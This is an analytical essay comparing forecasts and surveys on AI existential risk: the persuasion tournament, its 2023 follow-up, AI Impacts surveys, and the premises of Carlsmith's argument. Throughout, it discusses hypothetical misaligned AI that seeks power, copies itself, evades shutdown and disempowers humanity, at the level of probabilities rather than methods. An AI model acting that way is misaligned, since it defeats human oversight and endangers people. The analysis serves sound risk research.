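Bates says in his summary and conclusion that the chance of alignment turning out to be easy best separates low-risk worlds from high-risk ones. But in his results section he says that we would learn more by asking about containment (whether people could stop a misaligned AI from taking over) than about any other step. In the Effective Altruism Forum version, which he corrected after publication, the summary also names containment, but the conclusion still names alignment.

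His analysis compares simulated worlds with a risk below 3%, which he calls safe, with worlds with a risk above 35%, which he calls dangerous. For each question, he plotted the answers used to generate each kind of world. The evidence that the alignment question helps distinguish them is that answers of 20% or lower appeared in very many safe worlds and almost no dangerous ones.

But that is true of every question, because a product of probabilities can't be larger than the smallest of them. A world with a risk above 35% therefore can't contain an answer of 35% or less to any question. An answer of 20% on incentives, for example, would also rule out a dangerous world. The important thing is how often people give low answers to a question, and they did so less often on alignment difficulty, where the average was 73%, than the claim in his summary suggests.

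The two questions he found most informative were whether somebody would deliberately give AGI a catastrophic task and whether a misaligned system would disempower humanity. They also have the two lowest averages in the survey. He set the first aside because a deliberate catastrophe would kill most people anyway, which left the second, the containment question. He based these judgments on looking at the plots and warned that they are easy to misread, partly because safe worlds are much more common than dangerous ones.

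His other results also suggest that containment is the most disputed premise. Containment accounts for most of the gap between the experts and the full sample. When he removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers, disempowerment was the only question on which the remaining answers differed by a factor of ten or more. This result is the survey's best evidence about disagreement between individuals, and it doesn't depend on who counts as an expert. The weaker wording of premise 4 may have added to the spread on disempowerment, but it can't explain why these respondents agreed so closely that alignment would be hard.

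## What divided the two sides in the persuasion tournament and its follow-up?

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts thought human extinction from AI by 2100 about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. The tournament had no questions about Carlsmith's premises, so we have to infer the source of the disagreement from answers to other questions.

### How the tournament worked

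The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, with questions about AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change. Its posts are inconsistent about whether the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts or the reverse. The expert forecasts of AI catastrophe and extinction below come only from the experts who specialised in AI.

Participants went through four stages, revising their forecasts and their written reasons as they worked in teams. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes a competition between teams for cash prizes, meant to bring experts and superforecasters to shared estimates. The institute also gave prizes for good written reasons.

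Because nobody can yet check a forecast about 2100, the institute used reciprocal scoring for questions about years after 2030, rewarding people for correctly predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast. In both groups, those who did this best tended to give lower estimates of extinction risk. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, but only because they were better at predicting one another; both groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so a high score may reflect familiarity with their opinions more than insight into AI.

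Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

### The gap on catastrophe and the gap on progress

The tournament defined an AI catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The table compares the groups' median forecasts for these two outcomes, as reported by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with their forecasts of AI progress. The last four rows each show the probability the groups gave to an outcome that later occurred.

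| Question | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio | Points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% | 5.6 | 9.9 | 1.84 |
| Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% | 7.9 | 2.6 | 2.09 |
| AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% | 9.0 | 8.0 | 2.28 |
| AI reaches gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 | 6.3 | 1.39 |
| Result on MATH, a test of mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 | 12.1 | 0.98 |
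| Result on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 | 17.8 | 1.46 |
| Result on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 | 23.4 | 1.12 |

For the AGI question, forecasters predicted whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists.

Rosenberg and colleagues write that the groups often agreed about short-term developments in AI while disagreeing about extinction. Their example is when an AI would first win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, which superforecasters put at 2035 and experts at 2030. Whether the groups agreed about the short term depends on whether their forecasts are compared by ratio or by percentage points. The ratios are larger for catastrophe and extinction than for the test results, which supports their claim, but the largest ratio is for AGI by 2030. In percentage points, the groups disagree most about a reading test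 and least about extinction.

However, people who disagree about 2030 may agree about 2100. If one person expects AGI in 2029 and another expects it in 2045, they disagree sharply about whether it will arrive by 2030 but agree that it will arrive by 2100. To find out how much timelines contribute to the disagreement about extinction, we need to know how likely people would think extinction was if they assumed AGI would arrive by 2100.

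The institute asked about this in a survey after the tournament. Seventy-eight superforecasters and a little over 20 experts answered. Transformative AI here means any scenario in which world output in one year is at least 15% above its previous peak.

| Probability of extinction | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2100, with no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6.0 |
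| By 2100, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3.0 |
| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |
| By 2200, if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 5% | 1.7 |

These answers allow a rough split. Suppose AI can cause extinction by 2100 only if AGI arrives by 2070. Then:

P(extinction) = P(AGI by 2070) × P(extinction | AGI by 2070)

Dividing each group's overall risk estimate by its estimate conditional on AGI by 2070 gives the group's implied probability of AGI by that date. This is 22.5% for superforecasters (0.225% / 1%) and 33% for experts (2% / 6%). The groups therefore differ by a factor of 1.5 on timelines and by a factor of 6 on the risk given AGI. On a log scale, timelines account for about 18% of the gap in overall risk. If the calculation uses transformative AI instead of AGI, they account for about 50%.

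Neither figure is precise, because medians don't multiply exactly, the expert sample was small, and the conditional questions didn't define extinction or specify that AI had to cause it. Still, the figures suggest that timelines explain a substantial part of the gap but not all of it. The rest combines disagreements over premises 2 to 6. Misalignment could account for most of it or hardly any, and we can't calculate its share from these answers.

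### What participants argued about

The teams' written summaries give some idea of what lies behind the remainder. The two central questions were whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time and whether it would have a plausible way to cause a catastrophe. Teams also discussed whether AI would be misaligned, whether it would have any incentive to do harm, how suddenly it would arrive and whether people would give it power.

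On timelines, sceptical forecasters thought that AGI would need new scientific breakthroughs and pointed out that AI enthusiasts had often predicted it too early. Others replied that computing power had grown exponentially for decades and that AI had recently progressed faster than experts expected.

Sceptics mostly argued that killing everyone would be logistically difficult. Two million people live in the Sahara, and about ten thousand live in tribes with no contact with wider society. One team thought an AGI would have no more reason to hunt down remote villagers than people have to exterminate raccoons. Another expected the armed forces of several countries to attack an AI that tried to take over mines and chip factories. Those who were more worried suggested that an AI might design a pathogen or self-replicating machines, or that overconfident generals might use AI in their strategic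 planning and so start a nuclear war.

The logistical argument is partly relevant to disempowerment, because an AI that armies can defeat can't take power. But the point about remote villages is relevant only to extinction, because humans could permanently lose control of their future while millions of them went on living in deserts and forests. Some of the superforecasters' optimism may therefore come from the tournament's strict definition of extinction rather than from doubt about any of Carlsmith's first five premises.

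On deployment, some team members expected people to keep AI away from critical systems because the danger was obvious. Others thought people would hand those systems over because AI would run them much more efficiently. On alignment, some worried that researchers might get only a few attempts if AI improved very quickly.

### Complaints about the debate

Several participants thought the debate was too limited to test anyone's view. Rosenberg and colleagues quote Damien Laird, who saw team members write fewer comments and messages as the tournament went on. Another participant estimated that only about a third of their group joined the discussion, and another saw answers that made no sense, such as a higher probability that something would happen by 2030 than by 2050. However, one person thought the best discussions came in the later stages.

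Peter McCluskey, who took part as a superforecaster, complained that the organisers had spread the persuasion over 59 questions. He wanted to concentrate on a few cruxes, such as when unaligned AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly AI would pass from human to superhuman ability. He also noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He guessed that about half of the disagreement over AI's impact this century came from different views of how powerful it would become. This is one participant's impression, but it is close to the higher of the two estimates for timelines above.

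The choice of participants may also have widened the gap. About 42% of the experts, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a prominent concern. The tournament was also not completely independent of Carlsmith's report. Its background material included earlier estimates of AI risk, several of them exactly 5%, and one participant recalled that perhaps an eighth of their group had reused Carlsmith's method with their own numbers.

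### The 2023 follow-up

The institute designed its next study partly to answer these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out what evidence would change their minds. Eleven sceptics and eleven people concerned about AI took part for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

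The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The two groups debated online and in about 35 moderated video calls, in which each person had to summarise the other's view. At the end, each group could describe the other's best arguments well. Rosenberg and colleagues treat this as moderate evidence that the disagreement doesn't come from a failure to listen.

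The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. From start to end, the sceptics' median probability rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them gave the reaction of governments and the public to AI as the reason. The highest sceptic estimate was still below the lowest concerned estimate, at 2% and 2.4%. The institute had chosen people for their opposing views, so the size of this gap can't be generalised to other forecasters.

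The table shows the median answers to some of the other questions and the premise each question bears on most. Participants did not assume that the earlier premises were true, so these answers are not probabilities for the premises themselves.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned | Ratio | Closest premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms humans in over 95% of economically relevant intellectual fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% | 1.02 | Timelines |
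| Economic growth exceeds 15% in some year before 2070 | 2% | 43% | 22 | Timelines |
| Experts broadly agree on a theoretical solution to alignment by 2030 | 5% | 5% | 1.0 | Alignment difficulty |
| Developers try to shut down a costly AI after it seeks power, by 2030 | 5% | 30% | 6.0 | Alignment difficulty, high-impact failures |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown, by 2030 | 1% | 25% | 25 | High-impact failures, disempowerment |
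| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030 | 0.25% | 5% | 20 | High-impact failures |
| AI kills over 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% | 32 | The whole chain, with a milder outcome |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final answer | 0.12% | 20% | 167 | The whole chain |

The groups almost completely agree that AI will outperform people at most intellectual work by 2100, so that forecast doesn't explain the gap between them. But some sceptics thought that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, or that a long tail of tasks would still require humans. The groups also disagree by a factor of 22 about explosive economic growth by 2070. How much they disagree about timelines therefore depends on how powerful the AI has to be and by when.

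Even so, agreement about growth would leave most of the gap. If growth exceeded 15%, the median probability of catastrophe would be 0.5% for sceptics and 26% for the concerned group, a ratio of 52, compared with 250 for their initial answers. On a log scale, about 70% of the gap remains, which is within the range that the tournament's own survey suggested.

### What the alignment questions can tell us

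If experts agreed on a theoretical solution to alignment by 2030, the concerned group's median estimate would fall from 25% to 2%. The median sceptic's estimate would stay at 0.10%.

This counts against the idea that sceptics are relaxed mainly because they expect someone to solve alignment. Anyone who thinks that a catastrophe would have to come from misaligned AI should lower their estimate when researchers solve alignment, however low it already was. There are other explanations, though. Sceptics may not have trusted the experts who judged the solution, since the concerned group would have chosen them. Sceptics also generally gave little weight to theory, and people were supposed to spend only about ten minutes on these forecasts.

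When Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the best arguments on each side, sceptics mentioned alignment. Some expected researchers to make progress on it, and others saw no good reason to think AI would want to harm large numbers of people. But they also argued that 2100 is too soon, that killing everyone is hard and that many separate things would have to go wrong. The concerned group reversed this last argument, as Soares had done with Carlsmith, and said many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

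"Existential catastrophe" had a narrow meaning here too: extinction, or a collapse that kept world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. A future in which AI rules over billions of comfortable but powerless people wouldn't count, although it would satisfy Carlsmith's fifth premise and, in many people's view, his sixth. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had come to think an AI takeover without such a catastrophe was more likely.

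The question about the death of 60% of humanity partly tests how much the difficulty of killing the last survivors matters. Rosenberg and colleagues say that the two groups' forecasts were closer on this question than on existential catastrophe. The ratio between the forecasts is much smaller, at 32, but the gap in percentage points is larger, at 31 points compared with 20. Both groups found mass death more likely than existential catastrophe, so the difficulty of killing the last survivors explains part of the ratio, but it can't explain the whole disagreement.

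### How the study scored a crux

Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising ones. For each crux, participants gave the probability that it would happen and the probability of existential catastrophe if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated the probability of catastrophe if the crux didn't happen.

They then calculated the value of information, which is how much a person expects the answer to reduce her uncertainty. Let U be existential catastrophe and C the crux. A standard measure of uncertainty about an event with probability p is its entropy, which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%:

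H(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p)

Value of information = H(P(U)) − [P(C) × H(P(U | C)) + P(not C) × H(P(U | not C))]

In one of their examples, Alice thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that people will discover by 2030 that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Her probability of catastrophe would rise to 28% after such a discovery and fall to 15.7% without one. Her uncertainty about catastrophe, measured in natural logarithms, is 0.500 now, and she expects it to be about 0.490 once the crux is resolved, a reduction of about 2%. Knowing whether the catastrophe would happen would reduce it by 100%.

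By this measure, each group's best question that would be settled by 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would say their estimates had halved, which would remove 2.4% of the median participant's uncertainty. For sceptics, it was whether the median estimate of extinction risk among the tournament's superforecasters would rise to at least 5%, which would remove 1.2%. Neither question is tied to a particular premise, because the researchers or superforecasters could change their minds for any reason.

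Several much-discussed questions scored zero for the median person in both groups. These included whether the American economy would grow by at least 4% a year until 2030 and whether the US government would require companies to test AI systems before releasing them.

A second score, the value of discrimination, measures how much closer two people expect their views to be once they know the answer to a question. The highest-scoring question was whether evaluators would find by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, gain resources and evade shutdown. One of the two versions of this question was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant. The next best question came first for only seven pairs.

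Rosenberg and colleagues work through the calculation for two participants under invented names:

| | Blake, a sceptic | Yael, concerned | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Probability that evaluators find these abilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Probability of catastrophe if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Probability of catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

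The geometric mean of their odds gives a 22.17% chance that evaluators will find the abilities. Weighted by that chance, the expected gap is 21.48 points according to Rosenberg and colleagues, a reduction of 5.35%. (The rounded figures in the table give about 21.7 points and a reduction of 4.6%.)

The expected gap in points shrinks only because the calculation uses a lower chance of the discovery than Yael's 31.5%. Her two possible future estimates, weighted by her own probabilities, average out to her present 22.9%, as they must for anyone whose forecasts are consistent. If Blake had also given the discovery a 31.5% chance, the expected gap wouldn't have shrunk at all. The result therefore doesn't show that the crux accounts for 5% of the disagreement and other premises for the remaining 95%. In practice, most of the convergence would come from concerned people growing calmer if evaluators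 found nothing, rather than from sceptics becoming alarmed.

The question's label in the ten-minute version, "Evidence of misalignment", can also mislead. The question is about what AI can do, and a perfectly aligned system might have all three abilities. It therefore bears more on whether AI could cause enormous damage and escape human control than on whether alignment is hard.

Unlike the evaluators' question, the researchers' question was expected to increase disagreement, and by more than any other question. For the median pair, the expected increase was about 10% of the maximum possible score. Riley, who was concerned, would lower a 30% forecast to 15% if alignment researchers became less worried and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic, would stay at 0.0000001% either way.

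### A thousand years and two worldviews

The groups came much closer when the institute asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of bad outcomes. These included extinction, the loss of half the population because of misaligned AI, and a fall in average well-being to below 4 out of 10 because of misalignment, accidents or misuse. The median probability given to at least one of these happening was 30% among sceptics and 40% in the concerned group. The concerned group's median was therefore about 1.3 times the sceptics', compared with 167 times for existential catastrophe by 2100.

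The concerned group put most of its probability before 2100, while sceptics spread theirs more evenly over the thousand years. The median sceptic said AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant said 2045. Both groups expect AI to match people at intellectual work by 2100, so they seem to disagree about how long it will take to go from matching people to having power over them. That depends on how quickly AI improves further, how much control people give it and how well they resist, so the disagreement involves several of Carlsmith's premises.

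The thousand-year question allows more time and also counts more kinds of harm, including deliberate misuse, which Carlsmith's argument leaves out. Some of the agreement may therefore come from counting more harms rather than from allowing more time.

Rosenberg and colleagues name four main long-term disagreements:

- how long it will take for AI to far exceed humans in every relevant field, which bears on timelines
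- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, which bears on alignment difficulty
- whether killing everyone would still be hard for an advanced AI, which bears on disempowerment and on what counts as a catastrophe
- how well society will respond to the dangers, which bears on high-impact failures and disempowerment

They don't rank the four or say how much of the gap each explains.

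They also suspect that the groups disagree about more than AI. Sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid human extinction unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to less intelligent species when humans arrived, such as the large mammals that died out on most continents. Sceptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, and wanted to see AI behave dangerously in the real world before becoming much more worried. Like the general doubts that the 2023 MTAIR model lets users weigh against Carlsmith's argument, these differences don't belong to any one premise.

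### Cruxes from expert interviews

The institute also interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters to look for better cruxes (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024, *Conditional Trees*). It asked each person for the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100, then for plausible events that would substantially change that probability. A conditional tree is a diagram that branches according to whether each event happens, and every branch ends with a new probability of extinction.

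The team turned the interviews into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters judged how much each answer would change their minds. McCaslin and colleagues then compared 13 of these questions with ten popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 were more informative than all ten popular questions. Among questions that would be settled by 2030, the new ones were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

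The most informative question for the superforecasters was about AI causing large-scale deaths while the response was ineffective. Learning the answer would remove 6.3% of their uncertainty on average. The next most informative, at 3.6%, was whether by 2030 AI systems would take control of people's lives in ways such as freezing the assets of 1% of a country's population for more than a year or keeping 5% of its citizens from voting. Learning the answer to the most informative of the popular questions, about success in aligning highly advanced AI, would remove only 0.3%.

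Experts also valued questions about concrete harm, but they were more interested than superforecasters in whether researchers had managed to align AI. This fits the follow-up study, in which alignment mattered more to the concerned group. The evidence is weak, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, because very few people took part and all the experts were worried while all the superforecasters were fairly sceptical. The scores also measure what would change a person's mind, which may not be what that person and others disagree about. Two people could both find a question about alignment very informative and still give successful alignment the same probability.

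### Were the more accurate forecasters more worried?

By the middle of 2025, the institute knew the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. If the most accurate forecasters had also been the most worried, or the least, that would have been some reason to trust their view of the longer term.

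The two groups were also almost equally accurate overall, even though AI progress had surprised experts less. Both expected green technology to advance faster than it did, and experts were further off. The median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts, but the actual cost was $7.50. Experts expected faster progress than superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on hydrogen.

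Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. A method that does well on such questions may not help much in predicting an unprecedented event.

More of the tournament's questions, including the one about AGI, will have answers in 2030. Nearly all the cruxes from the follow-up will resolve by the end of that year.

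## What do surveys of AI researchers show about the source of disagreement?

Surveys of AI researchers have reached thousands of people, chosen for their publications regardless of their views on risk, whereas the tournament's follow-up picked people for their opposing views. But most of the survey questions are about dates and outcomes, and few are about the steps in between. We can therefore learn more from the surveys about how much researchers disagree than about which premise causes the disagreement.

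### How AI Impacts runs its surveys

The longest survey series comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024. The questions stayed nearly identical, so the rounds can be compared.

The fourth round took place in December 2024, before the AI progress of 2025 and 2026, but AI Impacts didn't publish the results until September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian financial outlet Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published in 2023 at six leading AI conferences and journals. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

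AI Impacts' *FAQ* explains that most questions go to only 5% to 50% of respondents, and that respondents are randomly assigned to different versions of a question. The groups who see different versions should therefore hold similar views. If their answers differ by more than chance would produce, the wording caused the difference.

### Dates for human-level AI

AI Impacts asks about human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents forecast when it will be feasible to build machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, which is called high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Others forecast when machines will be able to take over every occupation. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast gives each milestone a 50% chance. The 2016 figure for occupations is instead the median answer of 100 years, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

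| Round | HLMI | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2116 | about 55 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

In the 2024 survey, researchers expected machines to beat people at every task by 2042 but to be able to do every job only by 2098, 56 years later. Yet a machine that could do every task better than people should apparently be able to do every job too. According to Portfolio, the survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large, though the different definitions and phrasing may contribute.

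A gap that large makes it hard to use either date to measure disagreement over the timelines premise. HLMI also requires much more capability than Carlsmith's APS systems, so a researcher could expect HLMI after 2100 and still think APS systems are almost certain by 2070.

The combined forecast also hides how much individuals differ. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), which reports the 2023 round, gives a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. These figures combine each researcher's uncertainty with the disagreement between researchers. The 10% could come from every researcher thinking HLMI by 2027 is unlikely, or from one in ten being sure of it.

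Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 survey in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 researchers who had published or contributed to work on AI. Of these, 22.3% thought AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it within three to five years, and 3.9% thought it impossible. About half (52.4%) thought that reaching it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is too small to give more than a rough idea of how much researchers disagree, but a dispute about whether AGI already exists must be partly about what the term means.

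### Extinction or disempowerment

In its best-known question, AI Impacts asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version in 2023, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. In 2024 the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%.

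The answers varied widely around those medians. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of the 1,489 respondents answered at least 10% and 26% answered at least 25%. The upper quartile was therefore about 2.5 times the median. Given these shares, the pooled mean of 18.2% implies that the respondents who answered 25% or more averaged between about 27% and 60%.

The median doubled between the two rounds, but the mean rose by only 2.1 points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and if few choose anything between 5% and 10%, a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The 2023 figures fit this explanation. IFLScience's *Many artificial intelligence researchers think there's a chance AI could destroy humanity* quotes the paper as reporting that between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, put the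 risk above 10%. That share was already close to half, so a few more people answering 10% would have been enough to bring the median up to 10%.

In 2023, the three versions of the question produced inconsistent answers. The first put no limit on time or cause, the second asked only about the next hundred years, and the third asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI. The median was 5% for the first two and 10% for the third, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome and so can't be more probable than all of them together. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves.

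Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine. If so, extra detail in a question can raise people's estimates, which is the opposite of the effect Soares worried about.

### What remains when people assume human-level AI

Another question from AI Impacts comes closer to the conditional probabilities in Carlsmith's argument. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then divide 100% probability among five kinds of long-run impact, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad" (for example, human extinction). Because the question assumes HLMI, doubting that it will ever arrive is no reason to give a low answer. Manifold's prediction market page *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI* (2024) reproduces the question's wording.

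Respondents still disagreed about the risk in 2023, when 38% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance and the rest gave them less. Doubt about whether HLMI is possible can't explain that difference, so much of it must come from later steps in the argument. Forecasters' answers to the persuasion tournament's conditional questions support the same conclusion.

Expected dates could still affect answers indirectly, because researchers who accept the question's assumption may imagine different circumstances when they answer. A researcher who expects HLMI in 2030 may fear that nobody will have worked out how to make it safe by then, while one who expects it in 2090 may assume that somebody will have.

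Comparing this question with the unconditional ones should in principle show how much doubt about HLMI lowers people's estimates. If HLMI were the only route to catastrophe, estimates that assume it should be at least as high as the others. They were slightly lower, with 38% of respondents giving 10% or more, compared with 41% to 51% on the unconditional questions. Possible reasons are that the unconditional questions explicitly include permanent disempowerment, that AI might cause a catastrophe before it reaches HLMI, and that people who must divide 100% among five outcomes may give more thought to the good ones. Any effect of doubt about HLMI is too small to detect given these differences.

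The question also can't separate doubt about misalignment from doubt about takeover. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI will be misaligned and a 10% chance that a misaligned system would take over. Another gives 10% to misalignment and 50% to takeover. They differ by a factor of five on both steps, yet each would answer 5%. The version about humans' inability to control AI has the same problem, because control could fail when developers train or release a system, or when others try to stop it.

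In 2016, the median probabilities for the five outcomes, from best to worst, were 20%, 25%, 20%, 10% and 5%. These add up to 80%, although each respondent's answers had to add up to 100%. The total is 20 points short because some respondents gave an outcome far more than its median, and the published medians don't show which outcomes those were.

### Views on the alignment problem

AI Impacts asks about alignment through an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell argues that a highly capable system may have objectives that don't match human values, and that it will tend to protect itself and acquire resources to achieve those objectives. Respondents read an excerpt and judge, among other things, whether it points at an important problem. In 2023 they did not generally think that working on this problem today was more valuable than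 working on other problems in AI.

The surveys leave the alignment difficulty premise (premise 3) largely untested. A researcher might think alignment unimportant because it will be easy, which would imply a low probability for premise 3, or because current methods can't make progress on it, which would fit with a high one. They might also think dangerous systems are too far away. Russell's argument also combines the claims that objectives will go wrong and that power helps with almost any objective, so a person who rejects it may be rejecting either.

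Questions about concern show the division among researchers more clearly. In 2024, AI Impacts asked how much concern various scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Of the respondents, 46% said a powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 83% for AI that makes it easier to spread false information. Two respondents picked at random would fall on different sides about 50% of the time for misaligned AI, the maximum for a yes-or-no split, and 28% of the time for false information.

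Misaligned AI is therefore about as divisive as a scenario can be on this measure. But people can be unconcerned about it for reasons unrelated to alignment, such as expecting powerful AI to arrive after the thirty years. The other scenarios also don't correspond to Carlsmith's remaining premises. For example, nobody asked how concerned people were that governments would fail to stop a misaligned system. That question might have split them just as evenly.

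Many respondents favour more work on safety whatever they think of the danger. In the same round, 72% wanted more or much more research on AI safety. They split almost evenly over the pace of AI development in the next five years, with 34% preferring it to be faster, 29% the same and 34% slower.

### The dispute over explosive progress

The 2016 survey asked about one mechanism directly. Respondents judged the chance that the intelligence explosion argument is broadly correct, meaning the argument that AI systems able to improve AI would set off a rapid rise in capabilities. Their answers covered the whole scale:

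| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | 26% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 81–100% | 12% |

If the answers are evenly distributed within each band, the quartiles are at roughly 20% and 65%, about 45 points apart. That is wider than the 35-point gap between the quartiles for alignment difficulty among Carlsmith's reviewers and the 31-point gap among the superforecasters. The comparison is loose because the people and years differ and the 2016 respondents didn't assume any earlier premises.

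Explosive progress affects several of Carlsmith's premises, though he doesn't make it a premise of its own. If progress is fast, dangerous systems arrive sooner and people have less time to learn from accidents before a system can overpower them. Disagreement about explosive progress would therefore appear in people's answers on timelines, high-impact failures and disempowerment.

The dispute seems to have continued since then. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities, held in August and September 2025. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at the leading companies. Yet 20 of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, so at least some of them must agree that an explosion would be dangerous while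 disagreeing about how likely it is.

The Cybernews respondents were also divided. Of them, 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible and 7.8% found it not at all plausible.

### Which belief predicts a person's estimate?

To find out whether timelines or alignment matters more, an analyst would need to compare each respondent's answers across questions. This would show whether people who expect HLMI early, or people who think alignment is especially hard, give higher probabilities of extinction, and which belief predicts those probabilities better. AI Impacts released a reanalysis of the 2023 survey with open-source code in December 2024, but the published results mostly treat one question at a time.

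Randomly allocating questions would make the comparison harder, because fewer people would answer both. If a quarter of the respondents saw one question and an independently chosen half saw another, only about 347 of the 2,778 people in the 2023 survey would have answered both. That is still far more than in any of the exercises built on Carlsmith's premises, but requiring answers to a third randomly allocated question would reduce the number further.

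Even if early dates clearly predicted high estimates, the result would need careful interpretation. People might be worried because they expect the systems soon, or because they think researchers need longer to solve alignment. In the second case, their view of alignment would explain much of the effect attributed to the date. An analyst would also have to allow for wording effects, since a date for HLMI and a date for the automation of all occupations measure different things.

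In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts found few confident optimists or pessimists, and researchers with high hopes for advanced AI usually had serious fears about it as well. Much of the range of opinion among researchers may therefore come from uncertainty that most of them share, and less of it from groups with firm opposing views.

### Field's two camps

Severin Field's survey of AI experts found a more divided profession. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) set out to explain why Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 99% while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, considers it effectively zero. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the experts Field surveyed formed two polarised camps. One sees AI as a tool that people can control and considers the risk low, and the other sees it as an agent that people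 can't control and considers the risk high.

These camps differ on more than one premise. Whether AI will be a tool or an agent bears on timelines and incentives, and whether people can control it bears on alignment difficulty and disempowerment. Someone in the first camp has a reason to give low answers to all four, which would produce the kind of correlation seen among Carlsmith's reviewers.

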